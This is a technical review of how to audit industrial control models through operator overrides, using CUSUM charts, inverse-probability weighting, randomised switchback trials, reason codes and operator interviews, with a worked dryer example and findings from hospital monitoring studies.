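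In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a production system that calculates nearly the same measure. Their company, Liveline Technologies, has run learned control policies in automotive plants since 2023. Before deploying a new policy, the software averages the difference between the settings the policy suggests and those observed in plant data. The size of this difference counts against the policy, with a weight of 0.5, in a score that also includes simulated reward and process stability.

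This score has two drawbacks for an audit. First, positive and negative differences cancel, so a day shift that adds 5 °C and a night shift that subtracts 5 °C would average zero. The auditor should also calculate the average absolute difference. Second, the score treats established practice as the standard. This moves the new policy in the right direction if operators have been correcting for fouling, but it would equally preserve an unnecessary habit.

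Counting accepted recommendations gives small and large changes equal weight, which is a weakness even when there is no standing bias. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a study of software that recommends transfers, measures adoption by amount instead. Recommended transfers that operators accepted made up about 24% of the daily amount before deployment and 74% afterwards. According to the study, this does not measure financial benefit. The equivalent for the dryer is to add up degree-hours of correction, so that a correction of 5 °C for a week counts far more than one of 1 °C for an hour.

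Time at a narrowed limit is the share of time that a setting or result spends at a limit tighter than the documented one. *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008) covers advanced process control (APC), which includes MPC. It explains that a controller's on/off status is not enough, because operators may leave the controller on but tighten the limits on its most important settings so much that it can hardly act. The article, by two employees of the monitoring-software company Matrikon, proposes "effective utilization", which measures how much freedom the controller has left.

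Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, looked for narrowed limits on a working refinery column over 48 hours. They compared the limits set by operators with those in the technical documentation, then used a steady-state copy of the controller's model to estimate the loss from each difference. Eight of the 58 limits were restricting the controller at one point they examined, and operators had tightened three of those eight. One of the three returned to its documented value after 12 hours, and the researchers recommended examining the other two more closely.

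The paper's tool ranks limits by how much each unit of tightening worsens the controller's objective. Two of the three limits tied at 9,999 per unit. But operators had tightened one by 1 unit and the other by 10, so by its formula the second worsened the objective about ten times as much in total. A plant deciding which limit to restore first should use the total. These figures don't establish whether the operators were wrong, since a tighter limit may have protected equipment that the model represents badly.

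### A CUSUM chart of the correction

A CUSUM chart makes a lasting correction stand out from ordinary daily scatter. For each day the auditor calculates

*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *x* − *k*)

where *x* is the day's signed bias minus its average in the baseline period, and *k* is an allowance for normal variation. The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit.

Suppose the dryer's signed bias averaged 0 in the baseline period, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. To detect a shift of 5.3 °C, the auditor sets the allowance at half that, 2.65 °C, and the limit at 10 °C. After an operator enters the standing bias, *S* rises by an average of 2.65 °C a day and triggers the alarm on about the fourth day, when it reaches 10.60 °C. The override log has one entry from the first day and none after that.

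If daily values in an unchanged plant were independent and normally distributed, these settings would practically never give a false alarm, so the plant could use a lower limit. At 4 °C the chart would detect the shift in about two days on average and give a false alarm roughly once every three years.

Detecting slow fouling early requires a smaller allowance. Suppose the correction grows evenly from 0 to 5.3 °C over 100 days. With an allowance of 2.65 °C and a limit of 10 °C, nothing accumulates for the first 50 days, and the alarm comes on about day 69 if there is no scatter. With an allowance of 1 °C, it comes on about day 38, but there is a false alarm about every two and a half years.

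Real corrections are less independent than this, because one crew often leaves its settings for the next, so the auditor should test the chart on baseline data before relying on these rates. A second sum for negative corrections is also useful, as is a chart of the residual at the applied temperature. The residual can reveal the lowered target and the edited input, which leave no gap between the recommended and applied temperatures.

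### Published figures on uptime and lost benefit

Companies have long reported uptime, the share of time that a controller is in use. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* gives average uptimes for advanced controllers of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking company Solomon. It takes both figures from a 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*. The Oil & Gas Journal article also reports that predictive controllers and optimizers commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, citing a 2003 conference paper by Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling.

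These figures are more than 20 years old and should be read as history. The same article divides controllers into four groups:

- 25% fail within months.
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25% continue with reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10% deliver increased benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

It cites no source for this breakdown, and its author was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software.

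Another old figure is that 30% of control loops run in manual mode. The International Society of Automation (ISA) traces it to Ender, an executive at Techmation, which had worked at hundreds of facilities. A UK government programme used it in a 2001 report on the cost of poor control. The figure covers simple loops, so it is not a benchmark for control models.

Newer figures are no more reliable. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019), an advertisement for a white paper, cites a survey in which benefits fell by 30–50% within three years and could disappear within seven. In an undated publication, Flesher, Jain and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey put the use of installed advanced controllers on crucial units at 63%. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials*, also undated, says that in some cases less than 10% of installed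 controllers are active or optimized, and treats utilization below 80% as a warning sign. Honeywell sells control systems, and McKinsey sells advice on improving them. There does not appear to be a recent independent survey.

Even with better surveys, uptime would be a weak indicator of drift, because it falls for many reasons and can stay high while a model gets worse. In months 3 and 4 of the illustration, the dryer's uptime is 100%. Dhaliwal, in *Making APC Work*, notes that an application can be online and deliver little benefit. He also finds that the engineers responsible for these controllers often spend only 15–20% of their time on them. Comparing a plant with its own baseline period is more informative than comparing it with an industry average.

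### Habit, caution and other reasons for a correction

An operator may add 5 °C to a clean dryer as a safety margin, since wet product can lead to a complaint while slightly overdried product only wastes some fuel. Elnawawi and colleagues write that human operators typically run a plant with a bigger safety margin than MPC does. McKinsey describes a smelter where the temperature of the slag (molten waste rock) varied a lot. Operators set overly conservative temperature limits because the slag could freeze and stop the furnace if it got too cold.

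Operators may also reject a setting, even a correct one, because nobody can explain it. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says that an operator is obligated to turn off something unexplained, because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running.

Gu and colleagues report that when they switched off the part of the score that penalizes departures from established practice, operators overrode 23% of the deployed policies, although all had passed tests of accuracy and process stability. The test lasted six months at one facility and covered 15 policies. The 23% doesn't correspond to a whole number of policies, since three out of 15 would be 20% and four would be 27%. The data are the company's own. The result suggests that operators reject some models that look accurate, but it can't show whether they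 were being cautious or had noticed something the tests missed.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reviews why people depart from recommendations. They may have better information, weigh conflicting aims differently, or simply prefer human judgment. The paper cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, which suggests that merchants had a greater information advantage when the software had little history for a product. A control model may similarly have little history to draw on when a new feedstock arrives.

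There is some evidence that people override wrong advice more often than right advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the score when the tool displayed it incorrectly, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. This supports treating overrides as evidence of error, though screening calls is very different from running a dryer.

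Operators override some model outputs to test them. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of an operator who ignores a warning to replace a pump because she has a spare ready and wants to find out whether the prediction is right. Other overrides compensate for faults outside the model. According to *Controller Performance Monitoring* (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2014), as many as 60% of industrial control loops may have poor tuning, poor configuration or actuator problems. If a dryer's burner valve sticks, an operator may keep changing the temperature even though the model is fine.

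The residual at the applied temperature helps to separate some of these explanations.

| Illustration, feed at 30% | Gap | Measured product moisture | Residual at the applied temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouled dryer, operator corrects | +5.3 °C | 10.0% | 1.05 points |
| Feed sensor reads 1 point low, operator corrects | +5.0 °C | 10.0% | 1.00 points |
| Product sensor reads 1 point high, operator corrects | +5.0 °C | 10.0% | 1.00 points |
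| Clean dryer, cautious operator | +5.0 °C | 9.0% | 0 |
| Plant wants 9%, model keeps 10% | +5.0 °C | 9.0% | 0 |
| Bias left in force after cleaning | +5.3 °C | 8.95% | 0 |

In the first three rows, the model's predictions do not match the measurements. In the last three, the model predicts the product correctly, and the gap comes from a person's choice or an outdated setting.

The timing of a correction and differences between crews also help identify its cause. A correction that began on the day the model went into service is unlikely to be due to later fouling. One that grows over months and returns to zero after cleaning suggests fouling. If one crew adds 5 °C and the other two add nothing on the same feed, the cause is more likely to be habit than a change in the dryer, provided the first crew's correction does not stay in force during the next shift.

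An auditor cannot tell from the numbers whether the operator is being cautious or the product is now meant to be drier, since both cases give a gap of 5 °C, product at 9% and no residual. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the reason field in the event record, the current product specification or the operator's own account.

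## Estimating how the model would have done without the operator

Before a plant lets its control model run without an operator's corrections, someone should estimate how good the product would be. For every corrected hour, the records contain only the result of the operator's temperature. The auditor therefore has to estimate a counterfactual, the moisture the product would have had if the dryer had run at the recommended temperature. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the general version of this problem, off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one rule for choosing actions from data collected under another.

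The auditor should also state how long the model's recommended action would have been in force and whether any automatic correction term would have been running. If the operator withholds the correction for ten minutes, the dryer is still hot from the hours before. After two hours, it has settled at the temperature the recommended action produces. If the control model has an automatic correction term, that term may by then have made the same correction the operator would have made. The examples below assume that the dryer has time to settle and that the automatic term is frozen.

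### Why the uncorrected hours are a biased sample

Looking only at the hours when nobody intervened can underestimate the model's error. Suppose the dryer in the illustration runs for 100 hours, 60 on coarse material and 40 on fine. At the recommended temperature, coarse material comes out 0.2 points too wet and fine material 1.0 points too wet. Operators know that fine material is hard to dry, so they correct the temperature in 36 of its 40 hours.

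| Hours (illustration) | Number | Error at the recommended temperature | Left uncorrected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (coarse material) | 60 | 0.2 points | 60 | 1 |
| Hard (fine material) | 40 | 1.0 points | 4 | 10 |

The true average error at the model's temperatures is (60 × 0.2 + 40 × 1.0) / 100 = 0.52 points. The average over the 64 uncorrected hours is (60 × 0.2 + 4 × 1.0) / 64 = 0.25 points, less than half the true figure. A year of records from the same operators would also give 0.25 points.

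Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by giving each uncorrected hour a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that operators leave an hour of that kind alone. For fine material *p* is 4/40, so each of the four uncorrected hours gets a weight of 10 and represents itself and nine corrected hours. The weighted average is (60 × 0.2 + 4 × 10 × 1.0) / 100 = 0.52.

The weighted average is less precise, because four hours carry 40% of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² / 460, so the 64 hours give about as much precision as 22 equally weighted ones. If one of the four fine-material readings is 1 point too high, the estimate rises by 0.1 points.

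The opposite bias is also possible. If operators are too busy to intervene during start-ups, the uncorrected hours may include a higher proportion of bad hours than the record as a whole.

### Two assumptions behind the weights

Weighting assumes that operators sometimes choose not to intervene in each kind of state (positivity). It also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the operator's decision and the result (conditional exchangeability).

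The second assumption is harder to check. Suppose operators look at the fine material and intervene unless it is unusually loose, and loose material comes out 0.6 points too wet. The weighted average is then (12 + 4 × 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.36 instead of 0.52. An auditor couldn't detect this error from the records, because nobody recorded how loose the material was. A reason field in the event record would help if operators filled it in.

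An auditor who has only the sensor readings would also be missing part of what drove an automatic controller's actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), a study of learning from process data, notes that the actions of the plant's earlier controllers depended partly on their tuning and on an internal running sum of past errors.

*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) illustrates how much selection can matter. A conventional neural network that ignored selection predicted the results of maintenance accurately when maintenance was assigned at random, but poorly when the assignments were as selective as they would realistically be. A method that adjusted for selection remained accurate under the selective assignments.

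### When operators correct every hard hour

If operators correct all 40 hours of fine material, weighting can't recover the true average, because there are no uncorrected hours of fine material to weight. The auditor can still give a range. The other 60 hours average 0.2 points too wet. If engineers are confident that fine material would come out between 0 and 2 points too wet without correction, the true average is between 0.12 and 0.92 points too wet.

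A measured gain can narrow this range a lot. Suppose operators add 5 °C in each of the 40 hours and the product comes out on target. If each degree removes 0.20 points of moisture, as measured in a step test, the product would have been 5 × 0.20 = 1.0 points too wet without the correction, and the overall average is again 0.52. If the gain could be off by 10% in either direction, the average would be between 0.48 and 0.56. For a process as simple as the dryer, this calculation is probably better than weighting, even when a few uncorrected hours exist.

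The estimate depends on a gain measured in a physical test, because a model fitted to routine records may have learned nothing about the effect of an action. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this problem in building cooling plants. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions were the same throughout the data. Models trained on these data often ignored the actions completely and still had a low prediction error. The researchers found the fault by changing one action at a time in the model's inputs and comparing the predicted effect with what experts expected. They eventually trained only on data from the new controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one.

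### The hospital studies

The most developed methods for monitoring a model whose users act on its predictions come from medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how hospital staff may arrange follow-up care when a model warns that a patient is likely to be readmitted. If the care prevents the readmission, the warning looks wrong. An operator who dries the product properly despite a bad recommendation has the opposite effect and makes the model look right.

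Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated such a hospital model. For each patient, the clinician saw the predicted risk of an unplanned readmission within 30 days and decided whether to book a follow-up appointment. The researchers compared three criteria for deciding whether the model was still good enough:

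- Its predictions of readmission and of no readmission are right often enough on average.
- They are right often enough within each of several patient groups chosen in advance.
- Its predicted risks are not overconfident for any group, given the treatment.

Each criterion had two CUSUM charts, one using observational data, in which clinicians chose the treatment, and one using data with randomised treatment. The charts for the first two criteria used inverse-probability weights. A further chart did not adjust for the clinicians' decisions.

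The twelve simulated settings varied the deterioration in three ways. It affected outcomes either with or without follow-up; it affected all patients, a group that the charts tracked, or a group that matched none of the tracked ones; and it changed the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. The unadjusted chart gave the fastest alarm when the whole population changed, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Part of its speed came from a fall in apparent accuracy that began when clinicians started to use the model, before the model had got any worse.

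Among the adjusted charts, those for the third criterion consistently had the most power, and their lead tended to be larger when the deterioration was small or affected few patients. This lead is more convincing because the simulation favoured the weighted charts by treating the clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment as known almost exactly.

Randomisation sped up detection when outcomes with follow-up had changed, but slowed it when outcomes without follow-up had changed. Without it, clinicians mostly chose no follow-up, so randomising gave the charts more data on patients with follow-up and less on those without. Randomised treatment still favoured the model's advice, but less strongly than clinicians did. Under the simulation's formula, if the model predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, clinicians ordered it about 95% of the time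 and the randomised scheme assigned it about 73% of the time. These less extreme probabilities reduced the largest weights, which is why randomisation helped the first two criteria more than the third.

For a control model, the third criterion is close to charting the residual at the applied action. It needs no weights because it compares each result with the prediction for the action someone actually took. The hospital results are a good reason to start with this chart. But the chart doesn't estimate the moisture at 180 °C, and it doesn't work with a learned policy that makes no predictions. Feng and colleagues add that it is sensitive to a model that was badly calibrated from the start, and least informative about actions people rarely take.

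### Watching only the cases left alone

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions, either of which makes it safe to monitor only untreated patients. The first is conditional exchangeability, provided the chart compares patients with similar predicted risks. The second is that the selection bias stays constant over time. The untreated patients may then be healthier than average for their predicted risk, but a change in their outcomes still equals the change in everyone's.

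An estimate with a constant bias would be good enough for many drift audits, since they look for changes. Suppose the loose material that operators leave alone is always 0.4 points drier than the average fine material. If the model's error on the loose material rises from 0.6 to 0.9 points, its average error has also risen by 0.3 points.

Operators are likely to change their habits just as the model gets worse. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues made the clinicians' selection and the model's accuracy change at the same moment, and the chart's power fell by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated. It is quite plausible in a dryer, where operators see a wet sample within hours and start to correct more often. This removes the worst hours from the set of uncorrected hours.

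Trust in the model can also delay detection. When simulated clinicians treated nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model's performance deteriorated mainly among those patients, the alarm came much later. When the changes were largest at both ends of the risk scale, high trust made little difference. The equivalent in a plant would be a fault that mainly affects wet feed, for which operators always make corrections.

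The paper also applied its chart to past records of patients at risk of nausea after surgery. The researchers trained a model on data up to May 2019, left it unchanged and monitored it from December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. A real deterioration is plausible, because the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. But the researchers had set the false alarm probability at 20%, and a single alarm isn't enough to show that the method works.

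### What is different in a plant

Hospital treatment in these studies is a yes-or-no decision, whereas a dryer operator might add 1 °C, 3 °C or 5.3 °C. *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments* (2018) adapts weighting to this case by also counting hours in which the applied action was close to the recommended one, with more weight on closer matches. This assumes that nearby actions give similar results. In the fouled dryer, operators only add heat, so the nearby hours are all hotter than the recommendation and their errors do not cancel. If those hours average 1 °C above the recommendation, the estimate makes the product about 0.19 points too dry.

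Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each temperature, which is harder to estimate than the probability of a yes or no. *Policy Learning for Optimal Individualized Dose Intervals* (2022), a study of drug doses, reports that estimating the probability of each dose by regression gave "quite unstable inverse weights", and swit ​ched to methods that estimate the weights directly.

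Past actions also affect later states. Suppose an operator makes a new decision every hour and leaves fine material alone 10% of the time. The dryer takes about 105 minutes to settle, so the auditor needs two uncorrected hours in a row. The probability of that is 1%, which raises the weight from 10 to 100. For an eight-hour shift, the weight would be 100 million. Crews usually leave a setting in place for some time, so it makes more sense to treat each unbroken stretch as one decision. A month may then contain only a few dozen decisions.

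*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so the records don't show what other actions would have done. A standing bias has the same effect. The survey also notes that off-policy evaluation assumes the plant has not changed, which an auditor checking for drift can't take for granted. Using only recent records limits this problem but leaves the auditor with fewer uncorrected hours.

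If leaving a certain state alone could damage equipment, operators should correct it every time. There are then no uncorrected hours in that state, so positivity fails where the model's error matters most. The auditor should limit the estimate to the states that operators may leave alone, and report what share of operation this excludes.

### Industrial work so far

There seems to be no published case of a plant using weighted override records to estimate how its control model would have done alone, though companies could be doing this privately. The 2025 survey calls off-policy evaluation "underexplored" in process engineering.

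The closest industrial example is *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2024), which examines a simpler decision. Operators at a white-LED factory inspected each lot and decided whether to repeat a production step. Lots with severe defects were more likely to be reworked, so simply comparing reworked lots with the others would underestimate the benefit of rework. The researchers adjusted for the measured state of the lot and the equipment, and calculated how strongly an unrecorded factor could distort the result. Their improved decision rule raised the yield by 2–3% in a validation on factory data.

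The factory's operators did not all make the same decisions, and Schwarz and colleagues say they could not have improved on the operators' rule without this variation. A plant that standardises how operators correct its model may get a more consistent product, but it loses the variation that an auditor could learn from.

Other recent work uses operating records to build controllers. *HOFLON* (2025) covers start-ups and product changes in plants without a good simulator. It learns how valuable an action is and, separately, whether the records contain similar actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* reports the share of steps in which its controller leaves the range of the data. An auditor could calculate the same share for a control model's recommendations. In the illustration, if operators always correct the recommendations for fine material,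 40% of all recommendations have no uncorrected result to support an estimate.

### Short trials without compensation

The most direct way to measure how the model would do without corrections is to have the operator stop correcting it for a while, under strict limits. If the times are chosen at random, the auditor knows how likely a pause was at any given time, and the operator's hidden reasons can't influence the choice.

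In the fouled dryer, the auditor could run four-hour blocks in pairs, one with the operator's +5.3 °C adjustment and one without, and toss a coin to decide which comes first. The auditor would keep the automatic correction term frozen throughout and exclude the first 105 minutes of each block, while the dryer settles. Product moisture should be about 10% with the operator's adjustment and 11% without it.

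Six pairs take 48 hours, 24 of them uncorrected. If the correction made no difference, the chance of the uncorrected block being wetter in all six pairs, or drier in all six, would be 2/64, or about 3%. With four pairs it would be 12.5%. Recording moisture every second would not change this, because there is still only one coin toss per pair. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), which studies trials that alternate between two treatments, makes the same point about many observations with few independent assignments. Shorter blocks would allow more coin tosses, but the dryer would spend a larger part of each block settling. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this trade-off a central consideration in designing such experiments.

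The auditor should compare measured moisture rather than pass-or-fail results, because detecting a difference in failure rates can take many samples. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for the number of randomised cases needed to detect a difference between two yes-or-no outcomes. If 10% of corrected samples and 20% of uncorrected ones fail the specification, the formula gives 98 independent samples per group. That number provides only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and 80% power would take about twice as many.

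The cooling study shows that alternating trials are possible on working equipment. At each of two sites, the learned controller and the existing one alternated daily for about three months, and the researchers discarded two hours of data after each handover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports savings of 9% at a university and 13% at a mixed-use building. It also reports that the learned controller returned control to the existing one whenever it had no safe action available. This rule is sensible, but it can reintroduce selection bias. If the dryer's operator ends an uncorrected block early because the product is too wet, the auditor must keep that block in the results and count it as an early stop, because dropping it would remove the worst block from the comparison.

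The trial needs limits agreed beforehand, such as a product moisture at which the operator restores the correction. An hourly limit on changes and a waiting time between them, as in *Narrow and Deep*, would also help. The plant can also begin by removing half the correction. At 182.65 °C the fouled dryer's product should have about 10.5% moisture, and a much wetter result would be a reason to stop.

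Managers who can't order operators to leave the model's output uncorrected can ask them to. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) treats a recommendation as affecting the result only through the decision a person then makes, and a request can work the same way. Suppose a supervisor makes this request for a random half of the stretches with fine material. Operators leave 60% of those stretches uncorrected, and 10% of the other half. The average error is 0.6 points with the request and 0.1 points without it. Corrected product is on target, so dividing the difference in error (0.5 points) by the difference in the share left uncorrected (0.5) gives an average error of 1.0 points for an uncorrected stretch.

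This calculation fails if operators respond to the request by slowing the feed, because the request then affects the product through more than the operator's decision whether to correct. The result also applies only to stretches where the request changed that decision. It does not cover the 40% that operators corrected even after the request, where the model may have been furthest off.

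## What operators report, and how corrections reach the model

If operators keep correcting the dryer after a supervisor has asked them not to, someone should ask them why. They may have a good idea of the cause, or be working around the problem in ways the records don't show. They may also know things about the feed, maintenance or weather that never reach the model.

In the illustration, the record shows only that an operator added 5.3 °C on 14 March and left it in place. The operator might explain that nobody has cleaned the heating surfaces since autumn and that material from the outdoor pile is wetter after rain. She might add that the night crew slows the feed by 5% instead, which shows up in neither the temperature gap nor the residual. She can also say whether a clean dryer is making product at 9% moisture out of caution or at a customer's request, which the numbers cannot show.

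Operators can be right that something is wrong but mistaken about the cause, since fouling and a faulty feed sensor call for almost the same correction. They may also not realize that they contributed to a problem. In *Switching off*, Boder, a control consultant, describes an oil refinery where operators had turned off an optimizer and left it off. Over time they had tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimizer had no room to make changes. He says this is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

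### Reason codes

A reason code is a short explanation that an operator picks from a list when changing a recommended action. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but operators in a hurry may pick any code just to close the window.

Hospitals have better data than plants on the reasons people report for overrides, because their prescribing software prompts doctors for a reason when they override a warning. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override", which also gives no reason, for another 43.3%. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter.

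Two reviewers still judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides to be appropriate. The sample gave rare kinds of warning nearly as much weight as common ones, so 79% is not an estimate for all 4.2 million. But the result suggests that a missing reason is weak evidence of a bad decision.

Fatigue may partly explain this, since the software issued 323 warnings for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. A plant can reduce the burden by asking operators for a reason only when they enter or change a standing bias, rather than at each of the dryer's 90 monthly recommendations.

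The wording of the codes matters too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common override code was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which describes the doctor's next step but not any objection to the advice. The 98 typed comments were more informative, giving reasons such as disagreement with the recommendation or a patient who could not tolerate the drug. An optional comment field is therefore worth having even if most operators leave it empty.

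A columnist in Board Converting News (2023) notes that a single code for mechanical downtime cannot identify the faulty part, but that a crew trying to restart a machine may not take the time to choose among 25. Six codes would probably be enough for the dryer: wet sample, doubtful feed reading, new material, extra safety margin, trial and other. "Wet sample" is better than "fouling" because it records what the operator saw, whereas fouling is a conclusion that someone still has to test. The form should have no default code.

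Blame can also distort the codes. *Downtime Reason Codes*, a page by the software vendor SG Systems Global, argues that people choose the code that is safest for them if managers use the codes against them, and that codes entered at the end of a shift are "best-guess memory". The vendor offers no data for this, but it is plausible. The dryer's operators would probably underreport "extra safety margin", because choosing it means admitting that they used more fuel than necessary.

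### Shift logs and interviews

Shift logs contain more detail than codes, but related details are often scattered across entries. Zhukova, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Link Prediction for Event Logs in the Process Industry*, studied logs from seven German-speaking chemical and pharmaceutical plants. In their made-up example, one shift records a temperature spike in a reactor, the next recalibrates a cooling valve, and a third adds insulation, with unrelated entries in between. Staff can link such entries by hand, but most of the entries collected had no links.

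The researchers trained a model to find the links automatically. It beat two simpler methods by about 11 points, or 28%, which implies a score of roughly 52 out of 100. A tool like this could suggest entries for an auditor to read, but it would miss too much to replace the auditor's own reading. Searching by equipment code is also unreliable. *Generative User-Experience Research for Developing Domain-specific Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023), a case study at one chemical plant, found that staff sometimes left the structured fields empty even when the text contained the same information.

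The main bias in reviewing old logs is hindsight. An auditor who knows that the dryer was fouled may read "product slightly damp" as an early sign, but ignore the same words in a month when nothing was wrong. Classifying the entries before looking at the cleaning and repair records helps, as does having two people classify them separately. In the study by Alsaidan and colleagues, two hospital reviewers also judged each override separately before comparing answers. In a pilot, their agreement on which overrides were appropriate had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

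In a structured interview, the auditor asks operators from every crew the same questions. Boder recommends sitting down with several shift operators when designing a controller. The engineer asks how they run the unit by hand, which limits they watch, and what they do when the unit approaches one. The same questions suit an audit, followed by some about one particular correction:

- What did you notice before you changed the temperature?
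- What did you expect to happen at the recommended setting?
- Did you change anything else, such as the feed rate?
- What would make you remove the correction?

When asking an operator about a correction, the auditor should show only the charts that were available at the time, to limit hindsight. The operator's manager should not be present, and the end of a night shift is a bad time for the interview.

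*A qualitative study of safety and human factors challenges* draws on 15 in-depth interviews with control-room operators in three Iranian process industries. That is a reasonable number for finding out what concerns operators, but too few to estimate how many plants have a given problem.

### Research on using expert knowledge in monitoring

The engineer who responds to an alarm may never have spoken to the operators. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) proposed collecting experts' knowledge in advance as scenarios. Each scenario describes an event, how it would change the model's inputs, how long it might last and, optionally, how to respond. When the inputs shift, the software calculates how many times more probable the new readings are under each scenario than under the training data, a ratio called the Bayes factor.

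Suppose the dryer's daily average feed moisture is normally 30%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and operators expect 33% after heavy rain, with the same scatter. If the day's average is 32.5%, the Bayes factor for rain is e³, or about 20. But a feed sensor that reads 3 points high would explain the reading equally well, so the software would need other data, such as rainfall, to distinguish rain from a sensor fault. Like other alarms on the inputs, this one would miss fouling.

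The researchers tested the method only on simulated scenarios. It was generally most accurate when experts gave confident estimates that were close to the truth, but it could also identify scenarios from poor estimates if the experts had said they were uncertain. The paper's example is an online shop that predicts which customers will leave. The researchers had not yet tested whether experts could describe scenarios in enough detail, or whether engineers would find the method useful.

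*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, reviews 94 peer-reviewed studies from 2009 to 2024 that use context in monitoring. Context means any information beyond the model's inputs, its predictions and the true outcomes, so the dryer's cleaning dates would count. The survey classifies each use of context by the part of the system it concerns, what it describes about that part, and how it is represented, and finds 20 recurring combinations of the three. It also notes that engineers often document their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes.

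The survey's running example is another online shop, and its search terms did not target industrial processes. Its categories could help a plant decide what to record, but they are not evidence that any of the methods would work there.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used seven focus groups with 37 people from six organizations to study what teams do in practice. In five of the sessions, knowledge of what counts as a correct output was mainly in people's heads. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Another team had retrained a model on data from a temporary event, and the model's performance fell when the event ended. None of the participants used expert scenarios, written playbooks or causal graphs in production.

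Only one session covered industrial technology, with three data scientists and one machine-learning engineer from a small company. The others covered banking, financial technology and online retail. No plant operators took part, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without checking dashboards or incident records. The study therefore provides little evidence about control rooms, but it suggests that unwritten knowledge is a common problem even for teams of data scientists and machine-learning engineers.

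### From a report to a change

A plant needs a fixed way of handling operators' reports, because otherwise the correction may simply stay in force. The following steps would work for the dryer:

1. Sort the reports by urgency. A safety risk or product outside its specification needs action during the same shift, while a stable 5 °C correction can wait for a planned test.
2. Check the report against plant data, including samples, maintenance records and software versions.
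3. Classify the cause as sensor, plant, model or preference.
4. Repair the equipment, retrain the model or reject the correction.
5. Test the change, first by replay if it affects the software and then in a limited trial on the plant.
6. Tell the operator what the check found and what will happen next.

Hospital research again offers a precedent for the second step. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of studies of overrides, researchers accepted a doctor's stated reason only after checking it against records and guidelines. Likewise, if an operator says the trouble began on Tuesday, the auditor can look for anything that changed that day. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, one participant said his team recorded configuration versions, but nobody automatically compared them with shifts in the model's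 output.

The third step matters most, because the classification determines who tries to fix the problem.

| Cause | Evidence in the dryer (illustration) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An oven-dried feed sample shows 30% moisture, but the feed sensor shows 29% | Recalibrate the sensor and remove the correction |
| Plant | Samples confirm the sensors, replay passes, and product at 180 °C has 11.0% moisture | Clean the dryer and remove the correction |
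| Model | Replay fails, or a new material dries differently in a clean dryer | Restore the software, or retrain the model for that material |
| Preference | The residual at the applied temperature is zero | Check the target, then update it or reject the correction |

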